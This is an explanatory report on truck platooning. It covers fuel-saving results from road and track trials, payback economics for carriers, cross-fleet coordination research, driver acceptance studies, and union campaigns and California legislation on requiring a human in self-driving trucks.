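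In 2018 the truck maker MAN and the carrier DB Schenker ran two linked trucks between Munich and Nuremberg at night, first with dummy weights and then with real cargo. The trucks covered 35,000 kilometres, usually about 15 metres apart. Deutsche Bahn's *EDDI* (2019), the project's summary, reports fuel savings of 3% to 4% for the follower and about 1.3% for the leader, or roughly 2.4% for the pair.

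The HelmUK trial used three DAF trucks on the M5 and M6 between Avonmouth, near Bristol, and Stafford. They drove more than 12,000 miles over 58 days. On some days they platooned with a 0.8-second gap, or 19 metres, and on others they followed one another with ordinary adaptive cruise control, mostly at 1.6 seconds. The best estimate of the fuel saving from platooning was 0.5%, too small for the team to distinguish from zero.

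Over the whole route, the trucks used 1.6% less fuel on platooning days. They saved 4.2% on the M6, where they platooned only 13.6% of the time, and 0.5% on the M5, where they platooned 46.7% of the time. If platooning had caused the savings, the M5 saving should have been larger and the lead truck should have saved the least, but all three trucks saved about the same amount. The team found that traffic on the M6 had probably been worse on the days without platooning, so it relied on the M5 result.

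| Test | Gap | Compared with | Lead truck | Followers | Whole platoon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US National Renewable Energy Laboratory, track | 9 m | Trucks driving alone | – | – | 6.4% |
| National Research Council Canada, track | 17–43 m | Trucks driving alone | 0–1% | about 6% and 9% where the average was 5.2% | 5.2–7.8% |
| EDDI, motorway at night | 15–21 m | A truck driving alone | 1.3% | 3–4% | about 2.4% |
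| HelmUK, M5 motorway | 19 m | Trucks following on cruise control | −0.1% | 0.8% and 1.1% | 0.5% |

### Why the road savings were smaller

Much of the difference between the track and HelmUK comes from the choice of comparison. Before the road trial, the British team measured what three trucks save by following one another on ordinary adaptive cruise control. They used 2.9% less fuel than trucks driving alone. The team later estimated that an uninterrupted platoon would save another 4.1%. The two savings multiply:

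1 − (0.971 × 0.959) ≈ 0.069

The total of 6.9% is well within the Canadian range, so a truck's wake seems to help about as much on a British motorway as on a track. But carriers can get the 2.9% without buying platooning equipment.

National Highways defends this comparison on the grounds that a carrier must arrange for its trucks to travel together before they can platoon. Once they travel together, they can follow one another on the cruise control they already have, so comparing the platoon with a lone truck would credit the new equipment with savings that come from better scheduling. National Highways' comparison seems right for a carrier deciding whether to buy the equipment, while the comparison with a lone truck is better for measuring the physical effect of platooning.

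The rest of the loss came mostly from interruptions. Under HelmUK's safety rules, the trucks could stay close together past only 6 of the 60 junctions on the route, because cars joining the motorway need room. The junctions are about 5.6 kilometres apart, which is typical for England. A spell of platooning usually lasted two or three minutes, and no follower platooned for more than about eight at a time.

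Each interruption also uses fuel. Before a junction, the second truck slowed by 5 km/h and the third by 8 km/h to open the gaps, then both sped up to slightly above cruising speed to close them. A platoon had to hold together for 100 to 120 seconds to recover the extra fuel, which left perhaps a minute of real saving in a typical spell of platooning. When the team left out the stretches around unsuitable junctions on the M5, its estimate of the fuel saving rose from 0.5% to 2.5%.

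In Germany, each platoon split used about 0.1 litres of extra fuel. A one-way trip had four planned splits, two that the system made when the radio link failed and, on average, fewer than one because another vehicle cut in. Six splits would use about 0.6 litres, or around 1.4% of the roughly 43 litres that a truck burning 30 litres per 100 kilometres needs for the 145-kilometre trip.

Hills reduced the savings further. The German permit required the trucks to separate on slopes steeper than 4%, and they had to hold a fixed 80 km/h while linked. The comparison truck had GPS-based cruise control, which adjusts to the road ahead and can let the truck coast where the slope allows, but the platoon could not use it. New trucks that already save fuel this way have less to gain from platooning unless the whole platoon can coast together.

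Weather and traffic also limited the time in platoon. The German trucks could not platoon on wet roads, which ruled out about a quarter of the runs. Of the 145 kilometres between the two depots, 105 were suitable for platooning, and the trucks platooned for an average of about 73.

A shorter gap would save more fuel and reduce cut-ins, which were more frequent in Germany at 21 metres than at 15. But HelmUK had aimed for a gap of 0.5 seconds and settled on 0.8 because the trucks' braking varied too much. In England, each additional truck roughly halved the number of suitable junctions, and National Highways calculated that platoons of four or five would save less than platoons of three.

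Deutsche Bahn expects better results if the authorities relax the conditions of the permit, and HelmUK's data partly support this. On stretches where the trucks could platoon most of the time, they saved an estimated 2.6%. Even without interruptions, the saving over trucks on cruise control would have been 4.1%, less than the 5% that most British carriers wanted.

### What a carrier would earn

The yearly saving for one truck is

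fuel bill × share of distance spent platooning × saving while platooning.

National Highways assumes that a truck drives 117,500 kilometres a year and that equipment, training and a subscription cost about £3,000. Its results imply a fuel bill of about £30,450 a year. Suppose the truck spends 72% of its distance on trunk roads, platoons on half of its trips and saves 2.6% while doing so. It then platoons for 36% of its distance, and the saving is

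£30,450 × 0.36 × 0.026 ≈ £285 a year.

The carrier would need more than ten years to recover £3,000, and it would probably have sold the truck by then. The table applies the same formula to National Highways' other cases.

| How the truck operates | Share of distance platooning | Fuel saved while platooning | Saved per year | Years to recover £3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platoons on 5% of trips | 3.6% | 2.6% | £29 | 105 |
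| Platoons on half of trips | 36% | 2.6% | £285 | 10.5 |
| Mostly motorway, platoons on 90.5% of trips | 81% | 2.6% | £645 | 4.7 |
| As above, in lanes reserved for platoons | 81% | 4.1% | £1,017 | 3 |

National Highways' own estimate of the saving with the reserved lanes is somewhat higher, at about £1,240 a year, with a payback period of more than two years. That payback would satisfy some large carriers, but someone would have to provide the lanes.

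American carriers could save more because their fuel bills are larger. If a truck had a fuel bill of $90,000, in the middle of AIChE's range, and used 2.6% less fuel while platooning, it would save about $1,900 a year by platooning for 81% of its distance. A carrier that paid $4,000 for the equipment would recover the cost in just over two years. If the truck platooned for only 36% of its distance, that would take almost five years.

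Few carriers could get near 81%. DB Schenker, one of Europe's largest, found that about a quarter of the connections in its network had at least two departures a day to the same terminal, and that these accounted for nearly 40% of its kilometres. If trucks on these connections platooned for half the distance, as they did between Munich and Nuremberg, they would platoon for only 20% of its total kilometres. Deutsche Bahn thinks modest timetable changes and combining nearby destinations would raise the figure.

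### Finding a truck to follow

A carrier could platoon far more often if its trucks could follow any other carrier's trucks, but one truck usually has to wait for another. A truck that saves £645 a year by platooning saves about £2.60 per working day. If an hour of the driver's time costs the carrier £15, waiting ten minutes a day costs £2.50, nearly all of the saving.

The lead truck's owner has little reason to take part, since the others get most of the benefit. Rival carriers would have to tell one another where their trucks are going and when. British carriers also worried about linking their trucks to those of firms that might break the rules or secure their loads badly.

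*Large-Scale Multi-Fleet Platoon Coordination* (Bai, Johansson and colleagues, 2023) tests a matching method on a simulated Swedish road network with 5,000 trucks. Each truck has a fixed route through a series of hubs and a delivery deadline, and its total waiting time can be at most 10% of its driving time. At every hub, the software looks up when other trucks are due to leave for the same stretches of road. It then chooses the waiting times that earn the truck's own carrier the most after the cost of waiting.

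The method is fast because it checks only a few of the possible departure times. A truck should leave either immediately or at the same time as another truck, because any other wait delays it without gaining a partner. The software works backwards from the destination through these options, and over 98% of the decisions took less than ten seconds. In one example, a truck with 384 minutes of driving waited 15 minutes in total.

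The 5,000 trucks together saved 0.4% of their fuel when they could platoon only within their own fleets, and 5.5% with matching between fleets. A simpler scheme, which ignored other trucks' plans at later hubs, saved 3.2%. With full matching, trucks waited an average of three to four minutes each.

The 5.5% saving is too high to expect on real roads. It is an average over all trucks, including leaders and trucks that found no partner, so the followers must have saved much more, whereas HelmUK's followers saved about 1% on the M5. In the simulation, no truck missed a partner because of a traffic jam. The comparison between the schemes is more informative, because it shows that a shortage of partners within each fleet can prevent most of the possible savings.

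Small carriers lose the most from this shortage. On their own, small fleets in the simulation saved 0.03% of their fuel, medium fleets 0.38% and large fleets 1.4%. With matching, all three groups saved about 5.5%. Bai and colleagues cite figures showing that firms with 30 or fewer trucks own 38% of the heavy trucks in Texas.

Once trucks are matched, carriers must still settle who pays the leader. *Real-Time Cross-Fleet Pareto-Improving Truck Platoon Coordination* (Johansson, Sun and colleagues, 2022) divides the gain equally among the trucks on each stretch of road. Suppose every follower saves €6, and carrier A has two trucks at a hub while carrier B has one. Without cooperation, A pairs its own trucks and saves €6, and B saves nothing. If all three trucks form one platoon, it has two followers and saves €12. Each truck's share is €4, so A receives €8 and B receives €4, whichever truck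 leads.

Waiting costs reduce these amounts and could leave one carrier worse off. The coordinator at the hub therefore accepts only combinations in which every carrier earns at least as much as it would with its own trucks alone. To protect business secrets, each truck sends its arrival time, latest possible departure time and next stretch of road only to the next hub.

Bhosale and colleagues propose selling the use of a lead truck as a service. A company supplies the truck and its driver and sets a fee per kilometre, and each customer decides how far to follow. The customers' trucks drive themselves while in the platoon, so the company can charge for relieving their drivers as well as for saving fuel.

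British carriers did not want a third party to organise their platoons and preferred an in-cab system that would find partners on the road. National Highways considered a payment scheme too complex for the sums involved. An annual saving of £285 per truck leaves only about a pound per working day to share.

Partners would also be scarce at first. Carriers expected large fleets to buy the equipment new and small carriers to get it later in used trucks. Until many trucks had the equipment, it would add little to a truck's resale value, so large fleets would have to recover the whole cost themselves. Small carriers have good reason to wait, even though they would gain the most once enough trucks took part.

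### Why Daimler stopped and Peloton closed

Daimler, then the world's largest truck maker, gave up on platoons before the British trial reached the road. In January 2019 it announced that years of tests, mainly in the United States, had shown "no business case" for platoons of new, highly aerodynamic trucks on long American routes (Daimler Trucks, 2019). The trucks saved less fuel than expected even in perfect conditions, and they lost part of the savings when they had to speed up to reconnect. Daimler also had trouble forming platoons and keeping them together, according to SAE International, the engineering society.

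Martin Daum, who ran Daimler's truck business, said the savings from platooning did not justify the cost of the equipment, according to Heavy Duty Trucking. iMOVE Australia's *Daimler unhitches from truck platooning* quotes a speech in which he said that platoons save fuel in ideal conditions but not in real traffic.

Daimler gave no figures in its announcement, and it had self-driving trucks to promote. It was investing €500 million in them and expected them to work almost around the clock. Its point about aerodynamic trucks also fits poorly with the Canadian tests, where platooning cut fuel use by a larger percentage for trucks with streamlined trailers than for those with standard ones. Streamlined trucks burn less fuel to begin with, though, so they may not have saved more litres. HelmUK's results nevertheless bear out the rest of Daimler's account, and other truck makers told FHWA's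 evaluators that they too doubted the economics of platooning.

Peloton's chief executive, Josh Switkes, disagreed with Daimler. *Don't count truck platooning out just yet*, a column in the American trucking magazine CCJ, reports that the decision surprised him. The columnist saw two problems that Peloton could not control: platoons depend on the cooperation of other motorists, and the driver in front gains too little unless both trucks belong to the same company.

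Peloton had tried to make buying easy for carriers, who would pay a small installation fee and then a charge for each mile driven in a platoon. Carriers therefore risked little money, but Peloton took on the risk, because it earned nothing while a truck drove alone and could not charge more than the truck saved. On the earlier assumptions, an American truck that platooned for 36% of its distance would save about $840 a year, and Peloton's fee would have to come out of that.

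Peloton had promised its product for 2017 and began selling it in 2018. A year later it switched to developing a two-truck platoon with only one driver, which it was testing on closed tracks, according to IEEE Spectrum's *One Driver Steers Two Trucks With Peloton’s Autonomous Follow System*. By Bhosale and colleagues' figures, in which labour makes up 38% of operating costs, replacing one of two drivers would save up to 19% of those costs, whereas a 5% fuel saving would cut them by only 1.5%.

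Peloton shut down in 2021. SAE International's *Platooning still promising for trucking* (2022) treats the closure and Daimler's withdrawal as setbacks for platooning. The weak fuel savings probably contributed to the closure, since Peloton's first product depended on saving fuel, but they may not have been the only cause. Locomation, another American platoon developer, later closed because it could not raise more money, according to Mobility Engineering's *Autonomous Trucking Hits Rocky Road*. Investors were then abandoning other self-driving truck companies, including Embark, which did not depend on platoons.

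### Paid loads in Ohio

The American carrier Ease Logistics has since taken up platoons with a driver in each truck, as part of an Ohio transport department project to bring automated driving to rural roads. Its two linked trucks were to carry paying customers' freight, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Ease Logistics Testing Automated Truck Platooning in Ohio*. Ease called this a first for the United States, although Peloton had begun selling a similar system in 2018.

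The project avoids most of the problems that deter other carriers. Ease owns both trucks, so it has no partner to find or pay. The drivers choose when to link up, based on weather, road and traffic conditions. But they needed a combined 400 hours of training, and an ordinary carrier could hardly recover that cost from fuel savings. The state chose Ease to host a public research project that will supply data to federal regulators, so its participation is little evidence of whether a carrier would buy such a system with its own money.

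Other American carriers are putting their own freight on trucks built to drive alone, which don't have to leave at the same time as another truck. Roehl Transport began regular runs between Dallas and Houston with Kodiak's trucks in May 2026. Hirschbach's agreement with Aurora is larger but non-binding, according to Heavy Duty Trucking.

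## What drivers think of platooning

A platoon with a driver in every truck forms only if the drivers are willing to switch the system on. Drivers who have only heard about platooning are mostly wary of it. Most of those who have tried it had a better opinion of it afterwards, but they used it for short periods and with a driver in every truck.

### Drivers who have never platooned

Germany's KONVOI project (2005 to 2009) asked truck drivers about platooning but could not legally let them try it. Most were negative in group discussions, while a written survey found no clear opinion. In a 2018 Austrian study, about half of 25 professional drivers thought platooning would be useful. Most had doubts or fears, but they were also curious to test it.

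*Acceptance of truck platooning by professional drivers on German highways* (Castritius, Hecht and colleagues, 2020) describes these surveys and adds group discussions with 23 drivers from one German transport company, who watched a video about platooning. The discussions were the first stage of the driver study in EDDI, the German trial by MAN and DB Schenker. According to Deutsche Bahn, many of the drivers interviewed before the trial feared for their jobs. One said that if two trucks needed only one driver, the other driver would be at the job centre. Others thought that anybody would be able to do the work, or that employers would pay less for it.

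Dubljević, Ajmeri and colleagues (2021), in *Moral and Social Ramifications of Autonomous Vehicles*, interviewed four truck drivers and five Uber or Lyft drivers between December 2019 and March 2020. The questions were about self-driving vehicles in general, so the answers apply more to platoons with driverless followers than to platoons with a driver in every truck. The truck drivers spoke of the joy of driving, and the interviewees generally rejected some experts' view that driving jobs are unsatisfying. One truck driver thought it wrong to put so many people out of work, while another said that automation "shuts a lot of doors, but it opens a lot more".

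Almost all nine interviewees thought that self-driving vehicles were at least ten years away, but Aurora began hauling freight without drivers in Texas about five years later. Dubljević and colleagues argue that six interviews usually uncover 80% of the themes in a subject. But the ride-hailing drivers were mostly students earning extra money, and their concerns differed from the truck drivers'. The four interviews with truck drivers can show some of their worries, but not how common those worries are.

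Drivers who try platooning can learn whether the short gap between trucks frightens them, but not whether they will still have a job in ten years.

### Ten drivers between Munich and Nuremberg

Ten professional drivers, six of whom had taken part in the group discussions, then drove EDDI's two linked trucks. All were volunteers with 9 to 25 years of experience. They had 50 hours of training, including 20 on the motorway, followed by up to 20 hours of experimental drives and then runs with real freight. They drove both the lead truck and the follower. The system controlled the follower's speed and steering, but the follower's driver had to keep both hands on the wheel and supervise the system.

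The drivers filled in the same questionnaire before the training and after the last drive, about nine months apart. The table gives their average agreement on a scale from −2 (fully disagree) to 2 (fully agree).

| What the drivers rated | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The system is easy to use and learn | −0.15 | 1.30 |
| Platooning is safe | −0.09 | 0.66 |
| Platooning is useful to me | 0.10 | 0.70 |
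| Platooning is useful in general (fuel, traffic, the employer) | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Platooning raises a driver's standing | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| The 15-metre gap scares me | 0.70 | −1.40 |

The drivers' fear of the short gap changed most. Beforehand, some dreaded staring at a "white wall" all the way to Nuremberg. Afterwards, most said that following was relaxed and that they had got used to the distance during training. Many would have preferred a gap below 15 metres, because fewer cars would cut in. Seven of the ten drivers rated safety higher than before, one gave the same rating and two rated it slightly lower.

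After the trial, seven of the ten drivers said they would use the system if they had it, two were undecided and one would not. Deutsche Bahn says nine would use it, which fits the published answers only if the undecided drivers count as willing. The driver who would not use it said he enjoyed driving and did not want to be "guided by a computer".

Ten volunteers are too few to represent German truck drivers in general. There was also no comparison group, so the training and the press attention may explain part of the change. However, the volunteers were about as keen on technology as the 23 drivers in the group discussions, scoring 3.55 out of 5 for their attitude to it, compared with 3.48.

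Drivers in other road trials responded similarly. Those in HelmUK, the British trial, told National Highways that they found platooning safer than ordinary driving. In California, nine fleet drivers rated their satisfaction at 5.6 out of 7 after a day in linked trucks that they steered themselves, as Yang, Shladover and colleagues (2018) report in *A First Investigation of Truck Drivers' On-the-Road Experience*.

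### Forty-five minutes behind a trailer

The driver of a following truck has to watch a system that rarely needs help, with a trailer blocking much of the view. In California, eight of the nine drivers said they had most trouble seeing the road ahead at the two shortest gaps. On one run, the lead truck changed lanes to avoid a flat tyre in the road, and the driver behind had to swerve after it. In British modelling, most following drivers could not see direction signs or the electronic signs beside the motorway that show speed limits and lane closures, so they would have to rely on the lead driver to obey temporary restrictions.

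Hjälmdahl, Krupenia and Thorslund (2017), in *Driver behaviour and driver experience of partial and fully automated truck platooning*, tested how platooning affects drivers over a longer period. In a Swedish simulator, 24 male truck drivers each did three 45-minute drives. In one, they used ordinary cruise control. In the other two, they followed a truck at 10 metres, once steering themselves and once with the system steering as well.

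The drivers trusted both kinds of platooning less than cruise control, and found them less useful and less satisfying. Steering close behind the trailer was hard work. They made about eight more steering corrections a minute than with cruise control, and the trucks wandered more within their lane. When the system also steered, drivers reported less workload but rated their sleepiness 1.4 points higher on a nine-point scale than with cruise control.

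Hjälmdahl and colleagues also suggest that drivers in a platoon overestimate their awareness of what is happening around them, because these drivers gave higher scores on an awareness scale. This is doubtful, because the drivers may have been reporting that they were less aware. The scale belongs to a set adapted from aviation in which a high score normally means a worse result, and the researchers themselves interpret higher scores on the matching trust scale as less trust.

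Several differences could explain why the Swedish drivers liked platooning less than the German ones. The Swedish drivers had ten minutes of training, a shorter gap and a display that showed very little. They also compared the platoon with cruise control on an open road, so they may have disliked having a trailer in front of them as much as the automation.

The Swedish drivers also followed for much longer at a time. EDDI's trucks platooned about six times per trip, for roughly nine minutes on average and never more than half an hour. HelmUK's spells were shorter still. Recordings of the German drivers' brain activity showed no systematic difference between platooning and ordinary driving, but such short spells were unlikely to reveal the drowsiness seen in the simulator. Deutsche Bahn itself recommends testing longer spells.

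California PATH later designed a road test that could measure driver fatigue on longer trips. *Truck Platooning Early Deployment Assessment* (Lu, Shladover and colleagues, 2022) describes the plan. Linked trucks would run between California and Texas, with sensors to estimate fatigue from drivers' brain activity and a second system to check whether they were paying attention.

### The gaps that drivers choose

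The nine Californian drivers could choose among five gaps to the truck ahead. They drove the second and third trucks in a line of three on a 160-mile round trip from Richmond, near San Francisco, in normal traffic with empty trailers. They had 21 years of experience on average but hardly any with adaptive cruise control. Afterwards they ranked the gaps from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), and Yang and colleagues compared the rankings with the gaps the drivers had used.

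| Gap | Distance at 80 km/h | Average rank | Share of time, all drivers | Five cautious drivers | Four bolder drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 s | 13 m | 4.0 | 30% | 3% | 63% |
| 0.9 s | 20 m | 3.8 | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| 1.2 s | 27 m | 1.8 | 36% | 48% | 21% |
| 1.5 s | 33 m | 2.6 | 8% | 12% | 3% |
| 1.8 s | 40 m | 2.9 | 15% | 26% | 1% |

On average, the drivers liked the 1.2-second gap best and the 0.6-second gap least. They disliked the shortest gaps because the trailer ahead blocked their view of the road, and the longest because cars were more likely to cut in. Yet they spent 30% of their time at 0.6 seconds. Four drivers who used that gap for most of the trip accounted for almost all of this time. Yang and colleagues suspect that these four ranked it lower afterwards because they were thinking about safety.

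The four had driven tractor-trailers for an average of 28 years, compared with 16 for the others, and were more familiar with driver-assistance systems. Their experience may have made them bolder, but with so few drivers the difference could be due to chance. A survey of preferred gaps would have predicted their behaviour poorly.

Carriers may not lose much of the fuel savings if they let drivers choose the gap between trucks. The two gaps that the Californian drivers ranked highest are within the range where the Canadian track tests found no significant difference in fuel savings for trucks with standard trailers.

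### Taking back control

Cut-ins worried the German drivers before the trial and still bothered them afterwards. When a car enters the gap between two trucks, the driver has to judge whether the system is slowing the truck enough, and brake if not. The drivers reported 15 critical situations during the test drives, most of them cut-ins. They rated cut-ins 4.5 on average on a scale from 1 to 10, where 4 to 6 meant unpleasant and 7 to 9 dangerous. They said they could usually see a car coming and prepare for it.

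The Californian drivers rated their comfort with the system's response to cut-ins at 5.2 out of 7, but eight of the nine preferred to drive for themselves in heavy traffic, when cut-ins are frequent. Four mentioned slopes. The prototype relied mainly on engine braking, which could not hold a truck back on steep descents, and the drivers rated its reliability downhill at 3.1 out of 7. One driver wanted manual control near slip roads, where the sensors could not detect merging vehicles alongside the truck.

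Drivers can also carry habits from the platoon into ordinary driving. On a quarter of EDDI's runs, the driver behind stayed closer than the legal minimum of 50 metres after the trucks had separated, for an average of 12 minutes. At 80 km/h, that is 16 kilometres without the radio link that had made the short gap possible. Deutsche Bahn recommends covering this in training and adding a distance warning.

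These findings come mainly from routine driving. The Swedish simulator study deliberately left out emergencies and system failures, and EDDI's system was available 98% of the time. The trials therefore provide little evidence of how a driver would react to a sudden failure after an hour of uneventful following. The Japanese simulator tests suggest that some drivers would react too late at a 10-metre gap.

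### Following a stranger

The Californian drivers rated their need to trust the other drivers in a platoon at 6.9 out of 7. They wanted partners who would not be distracted. Several also wanted more information from the lead truck, such as a clearer warning when it braked, what traffic was ahead of it, and whether its driver had switched from automatic to manual control.

The drivers in EDDI trusted one another easily, with an average trust score of 1.65 on a scale from −2 to 2. But they all knew one another and doubted that they would trust an unfamiliar or inexperienced driver as quickly.

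This is a problem for schemes that match trucks from different fleets, because they would often put a driver behind a stranger. Castritius and colleagues recommend telling drivers something about their partners, and Yang and colleagues think it may be better to arrange platoons in advance within a fleet or with trusted firms.

Drivers also give up some independence. One German driver complained about having to wait for his partner before leaving. The ten drivers had no clear preference for leading, following or driving without a platoon, and wanted to be able to switch. Castritius and colleagues recommend letting drivers switch, which would also maintain the skills they need to take over.

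### The lead driver's load

Before the German trial, drivers expected the lead truck to be more stressful because of the colleague behind. One imagined the leader trembling and chain-smoking. But they found leading only slightly more demanding than usual. The leader had to think for the follower as well, and could see little of the following truck in the mirrors. Eye-tracking showed that lead drivers tended to look at the instrument display more often, because it showed what the truck behind was doing. Some looked away from the road for longer during handovers of control, although these glances averaged no more than two seconds, in which time a truck at 80 km/h covers 44 metres.

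HelmUK's drivers, by contrast, reported the lowest workload in the lead truck and the highest in the last one. The difference was small, and because the drivers did not take equal turns in each position, it may reflect who was driving more than the truck's position. HelmUK's following drivers also had to steer, which was the most tiring arrangement in the Swedish simulator, whereas EDDI's system steered the following trucks. Automating the following trucks may therefore leave the lead driver with the harder job.

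The trials in Germany, Britain and California all had a trained driver in every truck, who could brake or steer if something went wrong. In a one-driver platoon, only the lead truck has a driver, and KargoBot's largest platoons have five followers. The lead driver has to judge whether the whole line can fit through a gap in traffic, notice when a follower drops back, and deal with police and toll staff.

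Castritius and colleagues asked their ten drivers how much extra stress a driverless follower would cause compared with an ordinary trailer. The average answer was 3.2 on a scale from 1 (none) to 10 (much more). The drivers were imagining a single follower, and none had led a driverless one in the trial. With only ten answers, the average is also very imprecise, and its margin of error runs from 0.7, which is below the lowest possible answer, to 5.7. KargoBot's lead drivers do this work every day and would be much better able to answer the question.

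### Pay, skill and time at home

Many American truck drivers are paid by the mile, so they can lose money while waiting for another truck to platoon with. A driver who earns 60 cents a mile and averages 55 miles an hour would lose $5.50 a day from ten minutes of unpaid waiting. That is more than the carrier would gain, since the savings of about $840 a year per truck estimated earlier come to $3.40 per working day. A platoon also travels at the speed of its slowest truck, which in ENSEMBLE's example would cut the lead driver's hourly earnings from mileage by about 5%.

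An employed driver doesn't pay for fuel, so he or she benefits from the saving only if the carrier shares it. Some of the German drivers hoped platooning would raise their pay, while others expected to earn less because the job would need less skill. If automation later allowed them to do other work while following, such as dispatching, they would want at least 25% more pay, though one would refuse to do any other work while the truck drove itself.

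Owner-operators have different interests because they buy both the fuel and the equipment. They would keep all the fuel savings, but an owner with a single truck can platoon only with other firms' trucks, and so would have to follow or lead drivers they don't know. A driverless following truck offers them less, since much of what they sell is their own driving.

After the trial, the German drivers rated the system much easier to use than before, which is good for acceptance but also lends some support to the fear that anybody could do the job. Most of them also said that the system did not demand much of them. Deutsche Bahn nevertheless expects higher qualifications to improve the profession's image and attract young people. The drivers' answers gave little support for this. They thought platooning might impress colleagues but not the public, and their rating of its effect on their standing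 barely changed. The Californian drivers said that regular use of the system would make the job hardly any more attractive.

The trials could not test how platooning affects drivers' time at home, because EDDI's drivers made the same overnight return trip that other trucks already made, and the Californian drivers were back the same day.

Deutsche Bahn reports that by the end of the trial the drivers no longer saw platooning as a threat to their jobs. Their view was reasonable for the system they had used, which needed as many drivers as before. One of the ten still expected to lose his job to automation. Most of the others felt safe because somebody has to unload, deal with customers and drive through cities, but that is local work. One of them predicted that long-distance trips would become fully automatic and that people would still drive the last stretch to the customer. A one-driver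 platoon running between transfer hubs would divide the work in much the same way and take away most of the motorway driving these ten were doing.

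## The unions' case for a human in every truck

The Teamsters, the best-known union of American truck drivers, want the law to require a trained person in every self-driving truck. European transport unions ask for less. They want a say in how employers introduce the technology and a share of the money it saves.

These unions have campaigned more about driverless trucks than about platoons. The Teamsters (2026) do not mention platoons in announcing their lawsuit against California's new truck rules. The European Transport Workers' Federation (ETF) writes about autonomous vehicles in general, and the International Transport Workers' Federation has backed recommendations on driverless trucks. At a European meeting in June 2016, the employers came closest to describing a platoon when the carriers' association IRU said that long automated vehicles would look like trains running among private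 cars (European Commission, *Minutes of the working group meeting*, 2016). The British union Unite sent two representatives, but the minutes record only the ETF's joint view on automation.

A driverless follower has an empty cab, like the trucks the Teamsters oppose, but a professional driver is a short distance ahead, which weakens some of the unions' arguments.

### Somebody at the scene

A truck driver does more than drive. The driver checks the brakes and tyres before leaving, and tightens the straps if the load shifts on the way. If the truck breaks down, crashes or catches fire, the driver can set out warning triangles and tell firefighters what is in the trailer. Overdrive's *Teamsters vow fight after California clears road for autonomous trucks* (2026), a news round-up, reports that trucker Wade Dickinson helped pull another driver from a wrecked cab and gave first aid. Driving software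 cannot do this, although one rescue does not show how often drivers do.

ETF's *Autonomous vehicles need transport workers* (2026) lists work that will still need people, such as supervising and maintaining vehicles, recovering them after a breakdown and keeping cargo safe. Most of these workers could be in a control room, a depot or a recovery truck. The list is good evidence that automated freight needs staff, but not that each truck needs somebody aboard.

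Robotaxis provide better evidence for keeping a person aboard. When a power cut put out San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025, Waymo's driverless cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times. City dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved and spent 53 minutes on hold during one call, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). A person in the driver's seat could have driven each car away. The Teamsters point out that trucks are up to 16 times heavier than robotaxis and travel at motorway speeds, so a stranded truck could do far more harm.

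California has responded by trying to get help to the vehicle faster. Companies must now answer emergency services' calls within 30 seconds. SB 1246, which became law on 30 September 2026 (CalMatters, *SB 1246*), sets duties for remote staff and for local technicians who deal with incidents (Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance, *SB 1246*, 2026). It does not require anybody to ride in the vehicle.

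KargoBot's reliance on a lead driver supports the unions' claim that freight needs people on the road. But one driver can't look after six trucks as well as a driver in each could. If each truck is 17 metres long and the gaps are 20 metres, the line is about 200 metres long. The driver would have to stop all six to check a loose strap on the last one, and if the driver is hurt in a crash, nobody else is there to help.

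The Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association, the developers' lobby group in the United States, argues that a human-operator law would preserve an unacceptable level of safety, according to NewsNation's *FAQ*. Such a law would still let the software drive, so it would delay any safety benefit only if carriers refused to buy self-driving trucks that saved no wages. Many probably would refuse, because platoons with a driver in every truck save little on fuel, so the association's argument has some merit on economic grounds.

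### Who gets the savings

Peter Finn, a Teamsters leader in California, says companies invest in autonomous vehicles to "increase profits at the expense of public safety and middle-class careers" (Teamsters (2025)). The money saved by removing the driver goes first to whoever owns the truck or the software. Competition may pass some of it on to customers, but the displaced driver gets a share only if a contract or law provides one.

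Eduardo Chagas, then the ETF's general secretary, made a similar argument at a European Commission conference before the 2019 European elections. In his speech, *Automation in transport*, he said the federation was not against automation "per se". He wanted workers to share the gains, for instance through shorter working hours, and suggested a robot tax to pay for infrastructure and help workers through the change.

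Chagas's examples of bargaining over technology came mainly from ports. In Antwerp, an agreement requires employers to inform and consult workers before introducing new technology. At a container terminal in Rotterdam, talks broke down because management would not agree to a clause about moving remote-control rooms abroad. Californian truckers have reason to share that worry, because the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has confirmed that remote drivers may hold foreign licences. A company could therefore employ remote drivers outside the United States, which it could not do with a platoon's lead driver.

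Developers reply that trucking is already short of drivers. Jeff Farrah, head of their industry association, told LAist (2025) that "we need to figure out how to move more freight with less people". LAist adds that economists dispute the shortage. The ETF attributes recruitment problems to poor working conditions and weak enforcement of labour standards. If the ETF is right, employers could attract more drivers by improving the job, but automation would remove their need to do so.

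### A rule before the trucks arrive

Chagas doubted that retraining would be enough. He said that some transport workers would not suit the new jobs even after training, and that rising retirement ages would make the change harder. Drivers also have little power to enforce a promise of retraining, because they will have lost their jobs by the time the training is due. If the law already requires a person aboard, developers have to persuade legislators to change it. Once carriers have bought driverless trucks, unions have to persuade legislators to ban them, against opposition from companies that would lose money.

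The Teamsters have tried since 2023 to get such a law in California, where the DMV then barred self-driving vehicles above 10,000 pounds (4.5 tonnes) from public roads. Assembly Bill 316, by the Democrat Cecilia Aguiar-Curry, would have required a trained safety operator inside every self-driving vehicle above that weight. The bill would also have required the DMV to report on the technology's performance by 2029, or five years after testing began, according to Vote Smart's *Limits on Self-Driving Delivery Trucks and Requires a Trained "Safety" Driver*. Transport Topics' *Newsom Vetoes Bill Requiring Human in Autonomous Trucks* reports that the bill passed the Assembly 69 to 4 and the Senate 36 to 2.

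With an operator in every truck in California, the planned report could have shown how often operators had to step in, but not what happens when a truck with no one aboard catches fire or bursts a tyre. For that, the DMV would have needed data from states such as Texas.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 22 September 2023. In *AB 316 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2023), he called it "unnecessary" because the DMV had been able to regulate autonomous vehicles since 2012 and could suspend or revoke permits. The industry association had likewise argued that the bill would undermine expert regulators. Newsom told the state's labour agency to hold talks in 2024 on limiting the effect on jobs, and promised support for training.

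Lorena Gonzalez Fletcher, the head of the California Labor Federation, said officials were siding with technology companies and "trading our safety and jobs for increased corporate profits" (Fortune, 2023). Both votes had exceeded the two-thirds majority needed for an override, but the legislature did not override the veto.

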